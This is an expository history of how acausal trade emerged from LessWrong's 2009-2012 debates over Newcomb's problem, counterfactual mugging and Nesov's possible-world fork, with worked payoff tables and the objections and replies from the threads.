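# How acausal trade was formulated in LessWrong's updateless decision theory discussions, 2009 to 2012

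## The puzzles behind the idea: Newcomb's problem, the Prisoner's Dilemma and counterfactual mugging

Acausal trade is a deal between agents who cannot affect or communicate with each other. Each does what the other wants because each can predict that the other will do the same. The idea took shape between 2009 and 2012 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. It came out of discussions of decision theory, the study of how an agent with given beliefs and goals ought to choose. The forum's writers started with Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma, which were already decades old. In March 2009 Vladimir Nesov, a regular contributor, introduced a new problem in a post titled *Counterfactual Mugging*, and the argument over it led within months to the first talk of trade between possible worlds.

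### A decision theory for a machine that rewrites itself

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, started LessWrong in February 2009, seeding it with older blog posts, according to Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory*. Many of the forum's writers came to decision theory with an engineering worry, because they expected that somebody would one day build an AI able to read and rewrite its own code, including the code that makes its decisions. A commenter under MBlume's *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) connected this worry to "Friendly AI", the forum's term for a powerful AI that pursues human values. The builders of such a machine would want to prove that certain properties survive every rewriting. If its way of deciding does badly in some kinds of situation, the machine has a reason to replace it, and the builders can no longer confidently predict the replacement.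 The commenter added that a rival AI might exploit the weakness by setting up a situation in which the machine chooses to destroy itself.

Someone asked why the builders should not simply write the already modified AI. The answer was that the AI will face situations the builders never thought of, so they need a principle that holds up everywhere rather than a list of patches. The forum called this goal reflective consistency. A reflectively consistent agent would not want to replace its own way of deciding.

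Readable code also makes prediction more plausible. Humans run on "chaotic wetware", as a commenter under Nesov's post put it, but anyone with enough computing power can inspect a program and determine what it will output. The forum's puzzles therefore feature Omega, an imaginary and highly reliable predictor of other agents' choices. The same commenter described Omega as the limit as predictive power goes to infinity. Many readers thought such puzzles a waste of time. The defence, in the discussion under MBlume's post, was that testing a principle only on likely cases may miss the case where it fails. Omega also removes distractions by raising trust in the other party to 100 percent and reducing the chance of a repeat encounter to zero.

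### Newcomb's problem

Standard decision theory starts from expected utility, where utility is a number measuring how good an outcome is by the agent's own lights. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and another of the forum's central figures, describes the procedure in *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009). The agent takes each option in turn, goes through the possible states of the world, works out the utility of the option's consequences in each state, and combines the results into an average weighted by probability. In symbols, the expected utility of an act *a* is

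EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) × U(*a*, *s*),

where the sum runs over the states *s*. If utility is proportional to money, as the puzzles here assume, an even chance of $10 or nothing is worth $5.

The formula doesn't specify what counts as a consequence of an act. Under causal decision theory, the standard view, the consequences are only what lies causally downstream of the act, and everything else, including the past, stays as it is. This summary comes from Gary Drescher, whose book *Good and Real* (2006) several of the forum's writers had read closely.

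Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in 1969, challenges that answer. In Leslie's (1991) version, a transparent box contains a thousand dollars and an opaque box may contain a million. The chooser can take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. Before the choice, a predictor (called Omega on LessWrong) has put the million in the opaque box if it expected the chooser to take only that box, and otherwise left the box empty.

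| | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one. Omega has already made its prediction and the choice cannot change it, so an agent who follows causal decision theory takes both. But along the diagonal, where Omega's predictions are correct, people who take one box leave with $1,000,000, while those who take both leave with $1,000.

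One-boxers do better on average even if Omega is only slightly more accurate than chance. Suppose it predicts either choice correctly with probability *p*. One-boxers then average *p* × $1,000,000 and two-boxers average $1,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000, so one-boxers do better when *p* exceeds 0.5005. A commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging* calculated that 50.5 percent accuracy was enough for prizes in the ratio 100 to 1. Another thought that many ordinary people could predict that well after a conversation.

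Causal decision theorists accept that one-boxers end up richer on average, but deny that this bears on the choice. Their critics respond with a taunt known in philosophy as "Why ain'cha rich?". The dialogue *Newcomb University* mocks the position by describing an electrical outlet that is safe for children, animals and freshmen, and shocks only the experts in shock avoidance, who stick their fingers in. A two-boxer can answer that the predictor has chosen to reward a kind of irrationality. That reply is consistent, but uncomfortable for someone designing a machine, who can choose which kind of agent the predictor will find.

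According to Drescher, the answer to Newcomb's problem depends on whether the chooser can infer, "If I take both boxes, then probably so does the simulation of me that the predictor ran." Causal decision theory instead holds the simulation fixed and reasons that its choice need not match the chooser's, even though in fact it does. The difficulty for opponents of causal decision theory is justifying the inference without assuming the answer they want.

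A few readers objected that no such predictor could exist. One cited Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that no general method can determine the behaviour of every possible program. Others replied that many particular programs are still predictable, including a copy of an agent running on an ordinary computer. That seems right, and it is enough for the puzzle because Omega only has to predict the agent in front of it.

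### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma the predictor gives way to a second chooser. Two players each decide, out of contact with each other, whether to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs used in the discussion under Dai's post, listing player A's result first, the game looks like this:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

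If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and only 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 0 by defecting and loses 1 by cooperating. A's choice has no causal influence on B's, and B cannot retaliate later because the game is played only once. Under causal decision theory, A should therefore defect, and so should B. Each then gets 0, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated.

The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that the Prisoner's Dilemma is a Newcomb problem, because each player is related to the other roughly as the chooser is to the predictor. Leslie went further than Lewis was willing to, imagining a universe in two matching halves, where every inhabitant has a double who cannot fail to do the same thing. Throwing a stone at a bird in the near half is enough to kill a bird in the far half. Leslie called this "quasi-causing", which is not true causation but which he thought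 was just as good for guaranteeing that things get done. Drescher was less satisfied, because telling people to choose as though they were also choosing for everyone built like them assumes the desired answer. He thought this gap in the argument mattered more when the other party is only approximately similar.

The forum inherited the term "superrationality" for the cooperative answer to the Prisoner's Dilemma from Douglas Hofstadter's *Metamagical Themas* (1985). Hofstadter argued that players who know they reason alike should expect to reach the same conclusion, so the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and they prefer mutual cooperation. Drescher extended this argument to Newcomb's predictor, and then to choices whose only reward lies in what would have happened if a chance event had gone the other way.

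### Nesov's coin toss

In the puzzle called counterfactual mugging, Omega appears, says that it tossed a fair coin that came up tails, and asks for $100. Had the coin come up heads, Omega would have given the person $10,000, but only if that person would have paid the $100 on tails. Omega is completely honest and can work out what someone would have done in a situation that never arose. The person's answer will change nothing else in the world.

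Nesov compares two policies, a policy being a rule that fixes what an agent does for every observation it might receive.

| Policy | If heads | If tails | Value before the toss | Value once tails is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The $4,950 is 0.5 × $10,000 minus 0.5 × $100. Anyone offered the arrangement before the toss would accept it. But Omega asks for the $100 after the toss, when the probability of heads is zero and the $10,000 no longer adds anything to the expected value.

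Nesov's post rules out several easy solutions to the puzzle. The person learns of the game and the result at the same time, so they could not have signed a contract with a third party beforehand, agreeing to forfeit $1,000 for refusing Omega. Such a contract would have given them an ordinary reason to pay. After a reader asked about repeat play, Nesov added that Omega never comes back. The postscript also addresses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible result of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality. If the coin were quantum, a real counterpart of the person would collect the $10,000 in another branch. Nesov therefore stipulates that the coin lands the same way in nearly all branches, so that almost nobody gets the money.

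Nesov explained in the comments that counterfactual mugging was meant to be a case where the correct decision, as Nesov understood it, looks like losing. One-boxers in Newcomb's problem get the million, but a person who pays Omega gets nothing in return. According to the current LessWrong article, Nesov pointed out that "rationalists should win", a popular slogan on the forum, could be read as advice to keep the $100.

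According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, the established theories, causal and evidential decision theory, both refuse to pay. Evidential decision theory judges an act by what it is evidence for, and once the agent knows that the coin came up tails, paying is not evidence of good news. This sets the case apart from Newcomb's problem, where evidential reasoning favours taking only one box.

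Josh von Korff, a Berkeley physics student, had a similar idea before Nesov. Carl Shulman quoted a 2007 report of it by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran in a later comment on *Counterfactual mugging*. Von Korff imagined a traveller in ancient Greece who meets either a beggar or a god each day. His proposed rule for such cases was to plan all future decisions now, in the way that maximises expected utility as it stands now, and then stick to the plan.

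### Why pay?

One commenter asked doubters to imagine that the coin had landed heads. Omega walks up and says that it would have given them $10,000, but it simulated the tails case and the simulated person refused to pay. Anybody hearing this would wish to have been the sort of person who pays. Heads and tails were equally likely before the toss, so the wish makes sense then too, and being that sort of person means paying when the coin lands tails and Omega asks.

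The contributor MBlume turned this into a principle: what an agent would do in a situation and what it would like to have committed itself to doing there should be the same question. An earlier attempt at a rule was to take any action to which one's past self would have committed "given perfect knowledge", but MBlume immediately saw that a past self with perfect knowledge would have known the coin would land tails. The principle needs a past self who knows the rules of the game but not the result, and the contributors to the thread did not give a general account of what that past self should be assumed to know.

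The argument for paying is stronger for self-modifying machines. Suppose an AI has not met Omega and gives some small probability *q* to doing so. It expects nothing from the encounter if it would refuse to pay, and *q* × $4,950 if it would pay. However small *q* is, a policy of paying has the higher expected value, so an AI that can edit its own code will turn itself into an agent that pays. Refusing is therefore not reflectively consistent. A commenter who worked on decision systems stable under self-modification concluded that there is little point in studying theories that recommend refusal, because an agent that refuses will rewrite itself to pay.

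This shows that an agent with time to prepare should prepare. It is less clear whether it gives an agent caught by surprise a reason to pay. In the thread, a commenter named Brianm urged readers to commit themselves on the spot, since the commitment was worth *q* × $4,950 and cost nothing. Another commenter agreed, but noted that for someone who has never considered the matter until Omega appears, the commitment is worth *q* × $4,950 minus the $100 now due. It is then worth making only if the chance of another such encounter is above about 2 percent, and Nesov's puzzle sets that chance at zero.

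A later post, *Weird Random Newcomb Problem*, proposes a "universal precommitment" for the unprepared agent, a resolution to follow any commitment that would have been good to make in advance. This resolution applies to Omega's case without having to name Omega. But an agent still has to adopt it at some point, and one who does so only after hearing about the coin faces the same difficulty as before.

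Readers also tested the intuition with an everyday example. While you are out, a friend sees that a lottery with a $10,000 prize has only two tickets left and buys one in your name for $100. The ticket loses, and the friend asks you for the $100. Most people who replied thought that you owe it, but one of them observed that you have a long relationship with the friend to protect and none with Omega. The example also lacks a crucial feature of counterfactual mugging, since nothing suggests that the friend would have withheld the winnings from someone unwilling to cover the loss.

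### Why refuse?

The simplest objection is about timing. One commenter wrote that Omega's game rewards people for binding themselves before the coin toss, but that Omega asks for the money afterward. On this view, committing and paying are different acts, made with different information, and there is no reason to apply the same calculation to both. A rational agent should take account of what it learns, and this agent has learned that the coin came up tails. Another reader asked which state of knowledge one should use to evaluate the choice, and thought the natural answer was one's actual state. Given that knowledge, the best commitment to have made would be one not to pay.

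In June, a commenter on Dai's post restated the objection more sharply, arguing for keeping the $100 because "the game is over." On this view, paying in one branch gains nothing in another, so the case differs from Newcomb's problem, where the one-boxer gets the million. Another comment compared the puzzle to the Prisoner's Dilemma, where everybody knows that rational agents would do better if they all cooperated, but knowing this doesn't make them cooperate.

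A contributor called Caspian raised a different objection by imagining No-mega, a being as reliable as Omega that gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega and nothing to those who would have paid. If No-mega turns up with probability *p* and Omega otherwise, paying is worth (1 − *p*) × $4,950 and refusing is worth *p* × $10,000, so paying is the better policy only when *p* is below about 33 percent. This raised the question of why anyone should commit to pleasing one imaginary being and not the other. The reply was that the puzzle takes Omega's existence as given, while No-mega's is still a remote speculation.

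The problem with that reply is that it lets the agent use one observation, that Omega is here, but not another, that the coin came up tails. Defenders answered that the agent should do what its past self would have wanted it to do on meeting Omega, and that the past self would have considered it far more likely to meet Omega alone than with No-mega also looking on. This answer preserves the verdict but makes it depend on the probabilities the past self assigned.

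MBlume, who favoured paying, made the same point in July with a variant that replaced the coin with an urn holding a red or a blue marble and made the gain and the loss equal. The agent has spent years gathering evidence about the marble, and its estimate has risen and fallen. Omega looks in the urn, finds the marble blue, and asks to be paid. The agent must then decide which of its many past estimates to use in the calculation. With a fair coin the obvious figure is 0.5, so it is easy to overlook how much the answer depends on the estimate used.

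The demand for consistency can also lead to conclusions its supporters would not like. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) replaces the coin with a mathematical fact, the parity of the millionth digit of pi. An AI that can bet on such digits before computing them would have accepted the favourable bet. Consistency then seems to require it to still pay after calculating the digit, even when the answer looks as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

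Some readers tried to justify paying Omega by causal reasoning alone. Omega may predict by running a simulation, and a simulated person could not tell the difference. Whoever hears Omega's request might therefore be the simulation, in which case agreeing causes Omega to pay $10,000 to the original. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* later argued similarly that a causal decision theorist may both take one box and pay Omega. This argument depends on Omega running a simulation. As a commenter had already noted in 2009, Omega might predict the answer merely by checking which decision theory a person follows, and then there would be no simulated person whose agreement could cause the payment. The argument also requires the simulated person to care about the original's bank balance.

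### Two programs or one

Vladimir Slepnev, who posted as cousin_it, thought the puzzle disappeared once one specified when the plan was being chosen. In the thread under Dai's post, Slepnev wrote that before learning the result, the best plan is to commit oneself to being trustworthy. After learning it, the best plan is to keep the $100, and then to become trustworthy if more Omegas seem likely to come along. Slepnev saw nothing to explain beyond the fact that more information allows a better plan.

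Nesov replied that the later plan is not a separate plan. An agent that could write down a rule after learning the result could have written the same rule earlier, as a conditional instruction for what to do if the coin lands tails. Whatever the agent does on hearing the news follows a conditional rule already present in its mind, whether or not it ever deliberated about one. The agent therefore has a single program with a branch for tails, and Omega reads that branch.

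Slepnev answered with two programming tasks. In each, the solver submits a program that prints 0 or 1, and printing 0 has no effect.

- In one task, a program that prints 1 loses $100.
- In the other, a program that prints 1 gains $10,000 or loses $100 with equal probability.

The right answer is plainly 0 to the first and 1 to the second. Slepnev mocked the idea that a single program must be best for both, and asked for a mathematical statement of the problem, in the same style, that would show Nesov's and Yudkowsky's theories were useful. Nesov said the work was still in progress.

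Nesov was partly right. Slepnev's losing task does not describe the agent's whole situation, because it leaves out Omega, whose payment on heads depends on what the program prints on tails. But the existence of a single conditional rule does not settle whether to score it by the odds before the toss or by those after, which was the question in dispute. The first formal version in terms of programs came from Dai in August.

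Slepnev later supplied an argument for the other side. In the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma, which Slepnev and another contributor to the thread under *Counterfactual mugging* devised independently, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the person would have paid on the opposite result. People who always pay end up $9,900 richer whichever way the coin lands, while those who refuse because they ignore the result that did not happen get nothing. Unlike in the original puzzle, refusing always leaves them worse off in the actual world. The case shows that a general habit of disregarding unrealised outcomes can lose people money, but not that one should pay when, as in Nesov's version, the actual world offers nothing in return.

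Drescher, who later joined the forum's discussions, recognised the scenario. His book *Good and Real* contains a version of Newcomb's problem with two simulations, in which the agent finds the large box empty and, Drescher argues, should still leave the $1,000 behind. In both cases the agent knows how a random event turned out, yet gives up a small sum for the sake of a larger one it would have received had the event turned out differently. Drescher and Nesov both have the agent calculate with the original odds, which Drescher recommended even for everyday decisions. Drescher preferred Nesov's version because it needs only one simulation and the agent is told the result of the toss, whereas Drescher's agent has to deduce it. Both found the sacrifice easier to defend with a quantum coin, where the original odds describe something physically real.

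With an ordinary coin, the case for paying has to rest on what the agent values. A commenter under *Counterfactual mugging* pointed out that an agent built for a world where the coin lands tails, whose probabilities and preferences do not extend to any other world, has no reason to pay. An agent gives up the $100 because part of what it values is how things go in the world where the coin came up heads.

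## Summer 2009: the first argument that possible worlds can trade

Nesov's coin toss involved a single agent and what it would do on either result. The discussion moved to two agents with different goals in the comments on Dai's more technical post, *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, published on 7 June 2009, according to *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*. Dai had found a problem with one of the assumptions behind expected utility. Nesov replied that the problem was more general than Dai supposed, because "possible worlds can trade with each other".

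### The axiom and the two vaccines

The Axiom of Independence concerns gambles. Write *p*A + (1 − *p*)C for a gamble that yields A with probability *p* and C otherwise. The axiom says that, for any A, B, C and *p*, an agent prefers A to B if and only if it prefers

*p*A + (1 − *p*)C to *p*B + (1 − *p*)C.

Suppose a coin toss will decide whether you go on holiday or stay at work, and you must choose in advance between Rome and Oslo for the holiday. The time at work is the same either way, so it should make no difference to your choice. Dai stated this in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. Your preferences in one world should not depend on what happens in another, since only one of them is actual. This axiom of independence lets an agent work out the utility of an act in each world separately and then take the weighted average.

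Dai worried about indexical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about where or when you are in the world. If you don't know which of two rooms you are in, both rooms are still real. What happens in one can physically affect the other or change how much you care about what happens in the other.

Dai added a game to show the second possibility. While you sleep, someone makes a copy of you, and the two of you wake in identical rooms, each with three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to receive a vaccine that works. If exactly one vaccine works and you don't know which, both pressing C guarantees that one of you is protected, while both pressing A protects either both of you or neither.

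Expected utility theory has trouble describing this choice. If the consequence of pressing A is "I get vaccine A", it has no fixed utility, because its value depends on what the other person gets. If the consequence is "we both get vaccine A", it has a utility, but that utility is the same whether you are the original or the copy, so the probability of being the original does not affect the decision. Dai concluded that people who argue about such probabilities may not know what they are arguing about.

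Slepnev restated the game with two test subjects in numbered rooms, who each win $100 if they press buttons for different numbers. Both have a button marked "my room number". Slepnev asked what was so interesting about this game. Dai replied that the paradox had disappeared because Slepnev had turned it into game theory, which allows for interaction between players and does not ask how likely you are to be one of them. Dai (2002) had reached a similar conclusion on a mailing list. In Dai's example, one copy of a person chooses between a good television and a worse one, the other between a stereo and a television, and the same person receives both prizes. The copies want the same things, but the problem still calls for game theory because their decisions interact.

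Another commenter explained the difficulty by counting the values an agent can assign. Two players with three options each have nine joint decisions, and an agent that values each joint decision separately can express any preference among them. An agent that values each player's options on their own has only six numbers, three for each player. Six numbers are enough if the value of one player's option doesn't depend on what the other player gets, but in the vaccine game it does. You want the copy to get vaccine B when the original gets A, and A when the original gets B, so the copy's list would have to rank each vaccine above the other.

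Physical interaction causes a similar problem. In a commenter's example, button X pays $100 with probability *p* every time you press it, while button Y pays $150 with probability *p* but can pay only once. You enter the room twice, with your memory erased in between, so you press the same button both times. X is worth 2*p* × $100 and Y is worth (1 − (1 − *p*)²) × $150. On a single visit Y is always better, but over two visits it is better only if *p* is below two thirds. The commenter did not think this really broke the axiom, because someone who presses Y may be on the second visit with the prize already gone, and so faces a worse gamble than $150 with probability *p*.

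Years later, when a reader questioned the vaccine game, Dai came to a similar view of it. The post had assumed causal decision theory, so it considered only what one's own press would cause. But if your pressing C is strong evidence that the other person will too, then pressing it means that one of you gets A and the other gets B. That outcome is not a gamble between "both get A" and "both get B", so an agent can prefer it without violating Independence. Dai now thought the game was more of an argument against causal decision theory than against the axiom, although the cases of physical interaction might still count against the axiom.

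### From one agent to several

Nesov replied in 2009 that the problem affected any kind of uncertainty. He said independence was an approximation that was adequate for "our low-intelligence times" but would fail as it became possible to study counterfactuals. Two copies in the same world can influence each other through ordinary physics, but possible worlds have no physical connection, so a mind has to connect them by working out in one world what would have happened in the other. In counterfactual mugging, Omega's reasoning makes this connection.

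Dai asked what kind of decision theory could handle such cases. Nesov answered that an agent should compare whole strategies and choose its individual actions as parts of the best one. On this view, a single agent's actions at different times are like the actions of separate agents who share preferences and cooperate. Nesov then proposed treating agents with different preferences in the same way. The best global strategy would coordinate all their actions, including those of agents who exist only in non-actual worlds, and each agent would carry out its part.

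The last step is by far the hardest to justify. An agent's later selves mostly want what it wants, so its strategies can be compared on a single scale. When two agents have different goals, a strategy that is better by one agent's goals may be worse by the other's. Nesov's comment did not explain what "best" means in that case.

A sceptic in the thread thought the idea rested on a modelling mistake. In the sceptic's view, an agent whose possible futures appear to interact has described them incorrectly, and anyone who thinks the standard model is at fault should produce a situation that another model handles better.

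### The fork

Nesov responded with an example in which history forks into two possible worlds, each with probability 1/2. Agent A develops in one and agent B in the other. A can produce either U1 units of what A values or U2 units of what B values, where U2 is larger than U1. B can likewise produce either U1 units of what B values or U2 units of what A values. Each agent's expected utility is U1/2 if both produce what they themselves value, but rises to U2/2 if both produce what the other values. Nesov wrote that this "maps directly on the concept of trade".

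Nesov compared two of the four possible combinations, but the other two also matter. The table gives the expected utilities for all four, as evaluated before the fork, with U1 = 1 and U2 = 3. A's utility is listed first.

| | B keeps | B gives |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 0.5, 0.5 | 2, 0 |
| **A gives** | 0, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |

For example, if A keeps and B gives, A gets 1 in its own world and 3 in B's, which averages to 2, while B gets nothing in either. Whatever B does, A is better off by 0.5 if it keeps, and the same is true of B. Yet each gets 1.5 if both give and only 0.5 if both keep, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

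The sceptic immediately recognised the example as "a standard PD, only distributed across possible worlds". Putting two players in different worlds is no different from putting two prisoners in different cells, so Nesov needed a mechanism for cooperation that would also work in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. Nesov answered only that the example was meant to show how counterfactual mugging related to trade between worlds.

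The objection is right that the calculation from before the fork shows only that an arrangement exists which benefits both parties, not that either has a reason to carry out its side. In counterfactual mugging, the person who considers the toss in advance is the same person who later has to pay, with the same goals, and can choose one policy for both results. The fork example has no such person, because before the fork neither A nor B exists and nobody yet has either one's preferences.

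The example also does not obviously violate the Axiom of Independence. A's expected utility is still a weighted sum, with one term for what happens in its own world and one for B's. If there is a case for giving, it is that A cannot treat what happens in B's world as fixed when choosing its action in its own.

### When giving pays

Nobody in the thread wrote down a condition for when A should give, but one follows from the payoffs. Let *g* be the probability that B gives if A gives, and *k* the probability that B gives if A keeps. Then A's expected utilities are

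- giving: ½ × *g* × U2
- keeping: ½ × U1 + ½ × *k* × U2.

Giving is better when *g* × U2 is greater than U1 + *k* × U2, or in other words when

*g* − *k* > U1/U2.

A should give only if doing so raises the probability that B gives by more than U1/U2, which is one third with the numbers in the table. If the two choices are unrelated, as causal decision theory treats them, *g* equals *k* and A should keep. If the choices are certain to match, *g* − *k* is 1, and A should give whenever U2 is larger than U1.

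Nesov required that each agent be able to tell whether its counterfactual partner will abide by the deal, as Omega can in counterfactual mugging. That is not quite enough. If A can tell that B will give no matter what, then *g* and *k* are both 1 and A does best by keeping. B has to base its choice on its prediction, giving if it expects A to give and keeping otherwise. Even if both agents follow that rule, they may both give or both keep, and their predictions are correct in either case.

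Nesov also argued that an agent considering the problem in advance would want to commit to "counterfactual trade", Nesov's term for a deal between partners in different possible worlds, only one of which is actual. Going through with the trade later would then be reflectively consistent. This is the same argument as in the coin toss, and it addresses the objection that the agent already knows which world it is in. But A still gains nothing from its commitment unless B's behavior depends on it.

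One commenter accepted counterfactual mugging but rejected the fork. The commenter argued, roughly, that an agent gets a good offer from Omega only if it is willing to pay. Nobody makes an offer in the fork, so the commenter saw no benefit in committing to anything.

Trade can also benefit both agents when their worlds are not equally likely. Suppose A's world has probability 0.9 and B's has 0.1, with U1 and U2 as before. If each is certain to match the other, A loses 0.9 × 1 by giving and gains only 0.1 × 3, so it should refuse. But suppose A gives B only a share *x* of its resources, B still gives in full, and the payoffs scale in proportion. A then loses 0.9*x* and gains 0.3, so it benefits if *x* is below one third. B loses 0.1 and gains 2.7*x*, so it benefits if *x* is above about 4 percent. Any share in between benefits both, but the agents can't negotiate, so they must arrive at the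 same figure independently.

The agents must also have the same partner in mind. Nesov's fork helps by giving the two worlds a shared past and stating what each agent can do. Later uses of the idea were looser. *Counterfactual trade* (owencb, 2015) considers the counterfactual in which two parties' positions are reversed, and a commenter, gjm, asked what that could mean. gjm's example was a white slaveowner in the early nineteenth-century United States. gjm found it hard to see any possible world that resembled the real one except that owner and slave had changed places. Without a definite alternative world, the slaveowner has no definite partner whose choice to predict.

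### Caring about a world one is absent from

Even if B is sure to reciprocate, A gains only if A values what B does in a world that does not contain A. The commenter who rejected the fork initially objected that B cannot use what A makes for it, because the goods are in A's world. Unless someone can carry them across, the goods are worthless and both agents have given up something for nothing.

Nesov replied that this treats utility as something that has to be carried from one place to another. Utility measures how well things have gone by the agent's own standards, with all the consequences taken into account, so it has no location. If A's action produces something that counts as good for B, there is no further question of how B will use it. The proper objection would be that nothing A does could count as good for B.

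The commenter took the suggestion and argued that A cannot produce value for B because B does not exist in A's world. Nesov answered that people plainly care about situations they are absent from. Hardly anyone would accept a penny a day for life if it meant that everyone else would be tortured forever after the recipient died, although that would be a good deal for someone who cared only about situations they were present in. The commenter replied that some things are pleasant for a person who is alive but worthless, or even repellent, when that person is dead.

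Nesov could agree with this. B may prefer X to Y in one world and Y to X in another, and the value assigned to each outcome already reflects such differences. The commenter then recognised a confusion between an action that produces utility and the utility itself, and noticed that Nesov's example had assumed from the start that A could produce value for B. The commenter accepted the argument "so far", but had a vague feeling that Nesov had applied it where that assumption might not hold.

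That reservation is reasonable, because the penny example shows only that people care about the actual world after they have left it. The fork requires an agent to care about a world that never becomes actual. Someone could consistently care a great deal about future generations and not at all about people who might have existed but didn't. Nesov claimed only that, for most preferences and for human-like morality in particular, B's absence is no reason to disregard a world. He did not claim that every possible agent must care.

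If A values what happens in B's world at only a fraction *d* of its full value, U2 in the condition for giving becomes *d* × U2, and the required increase in probability becomes U1/(*d* × U2). With U1 = 1 and U2 = 3, no trade is possible once *d* falls to one third or below, however reliably the two agents predict each other. An agent that cares only about its own world has a *d* of zero and will never trade.

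### Dai's global trade

Dai called the idea's implications "fairly radical". The argument combined Nesov's claim with Yudkowsky's claim that agents who know each other's source code should cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Dai began with two such agents in the same world, who could cooperate by both adopting the same preferences, a compromise between what each wants. Dai then considered two agents in different possible worlds, each of which has identified the other as a counterfactual agent. They too should adopt common preferences, each expecting the other to do the same. If every pair did this, or everyone made "a single global trade" at once, all sufficiently intelligent and reflective agents in all possible worlds would end up with the same preferences.

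Dai had been thinking about shared preferences for some time. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared two AIs that want to cooperate to two companies that do. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities when one side knows more than the other. Merging avoids some of these problems but creates new ones, because managers and employees may not act in the owners' interests. Dai suspected that AIs would find merging much more attractive than companies do, since two AIs could create a third to act for both.

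That September, Dai noted that the global compromise might not maximise expected utility. The reason was presumably one Dai had given in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), which is that two AIs that are each rational by the standards of expected utility theory may be unwilling to merge into a third AI that is rational by the same standards, but willing to merge into one that isn't. An example from the later comments under *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* illustrates the difficulty. A mother has one car to give and is indifferent between giving it to her son and her daughter, but she would rather toss a coin than simply pick one of them. On the face of it, this violates Independence, because a gamble between two equally good outcomes should be exactly as good as either. Agents who want a fair compromise over something they can't divide may well have the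 same preference.

Dai's inference depends on several assumptions that the fork example does not support. The first step assumes that agents who know each other's code will cooperate, which is the point in dispute in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The second step works only if each agent can identify the other across worlds. The inference also assumes that agents would gain from a universal bargain, but some may have nothing to gain, either because they care only about their own world or because nobody in other worlds can produce much of what they want.

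Still, a commenter on a much later post, *acausal normalcy*, drew a similar conclusion from evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that agents in a vast universe have reason to cooperate with distant agents who think as they do. The commenter argued that there would be a single best compromise morality, and that anyone who departed from it would miss out on gains from trade. The commenter's own values should then have very little influence on their actions, since those values are one sample among countless others. The commenter would instead rely mostly on what can be inferred about the distribution of values and resources across the universe.

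### Merging as a description

Nesov agreed that something like Dai's global trade followed, and added a case involving a paperclip maximizer, the forum's stock example of an unfriendly AI, which wants only as many paperclips as possible. But Nesov did not think the agents had to change what they want, and called merging "just a way of looking at the system". The same behaviour by three cooperating agents can be described as that of three agents, of two (with the first pair merged), or of one.

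In the fork example, if A and B both give, each acts exactly as a single agent maximising the sum of their utilities would. In A's world, that agent would choose 3 units for B over 1 for A, and in B's world, 3 units for A over 1 for B. But A's goals have not changed, and it gives because it expects B to give. An observer could not tell from this one action whether A had adopted B's goals or made a deal.

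An agent that has adopted the common preferences will keep serving them even if it learns that its partner will not reciprocate, whereas an agent that is only trading will stop. Dai's version therefore requires more than the argument from mutual benefit can support, and Nesov's requires less.

In a later discussion on the forum, someone noted that perfect bargaining in ordinary trade, where people can talk to each other, would also lead them to act as if they were maximising a single measure of welfare, with each person's welfare weighted by what they had to offer. This would not mean that the traders had all come to want the same things.

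### Which bargain?

Dai wanted to know how the compromise would be chosen. Choosing it would require a rule that takes the agents and their probabilities, preferences and resources, and returns a single set of preferences. Dai asked whether the rule had to be uniquely fair or obvious, so that everyone could agree to it without discussion.

Nesov thought the global arrangement must be a Pareto improvement over whatever any smaller group of the agents could achieve by cooperating, meaning that it makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. One might settle the details by dividing every agent into its elementary preferences and treating each preference as a party to the deal, weighted by how much control it has over the world.

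This reminded Dai of cooperative game theory, which Dai was only then learning. Its simplest solution is the core, the set of outcomes in which no player or group of players could do better by leaving and acting for themselves. Nesov was doubtful at first, having understood the core as a kind of Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The arrangement Nesov had in mind did not need to be stable in that way.

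Dai replied that the core doesn't need to be either. The extra payoff from defecting against a cooperator doesn't count as something a player could achieve alone, because it relies on the other's cooperation. Dai suggested imagining an agreement phase followed by an action phase. Players may walk away and form a different agreement during the agreement phase, but may not deviate from what they agreed during the action phase.

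In the fork, this rules out three of the four combinations in the table. If both keep, the pair can do better by both giving. If A keeps while B gives, B gets 0 but could have had 0.5 by walking away, and the same is true of A if the roles are reversed. The only combination left is for both to give, which yields 1.5 each.

The core is less decisive when the agents can make more varied agreements. Suppose B always gives and A gives with probability *x*. A then expects 2 − 0.5*x* and B expects 1.5*x*. B has no reason to walk away as long as *x* is at least one third, and no other agreement would make both better off. Every such *x* therefore gives an outcome in the core, including one where A expects about 1.83 and B only 0.5. Choosing the even split would require some other justification, such as symmetry, and real agents in different worlds are unlikely to be so symmetrical.

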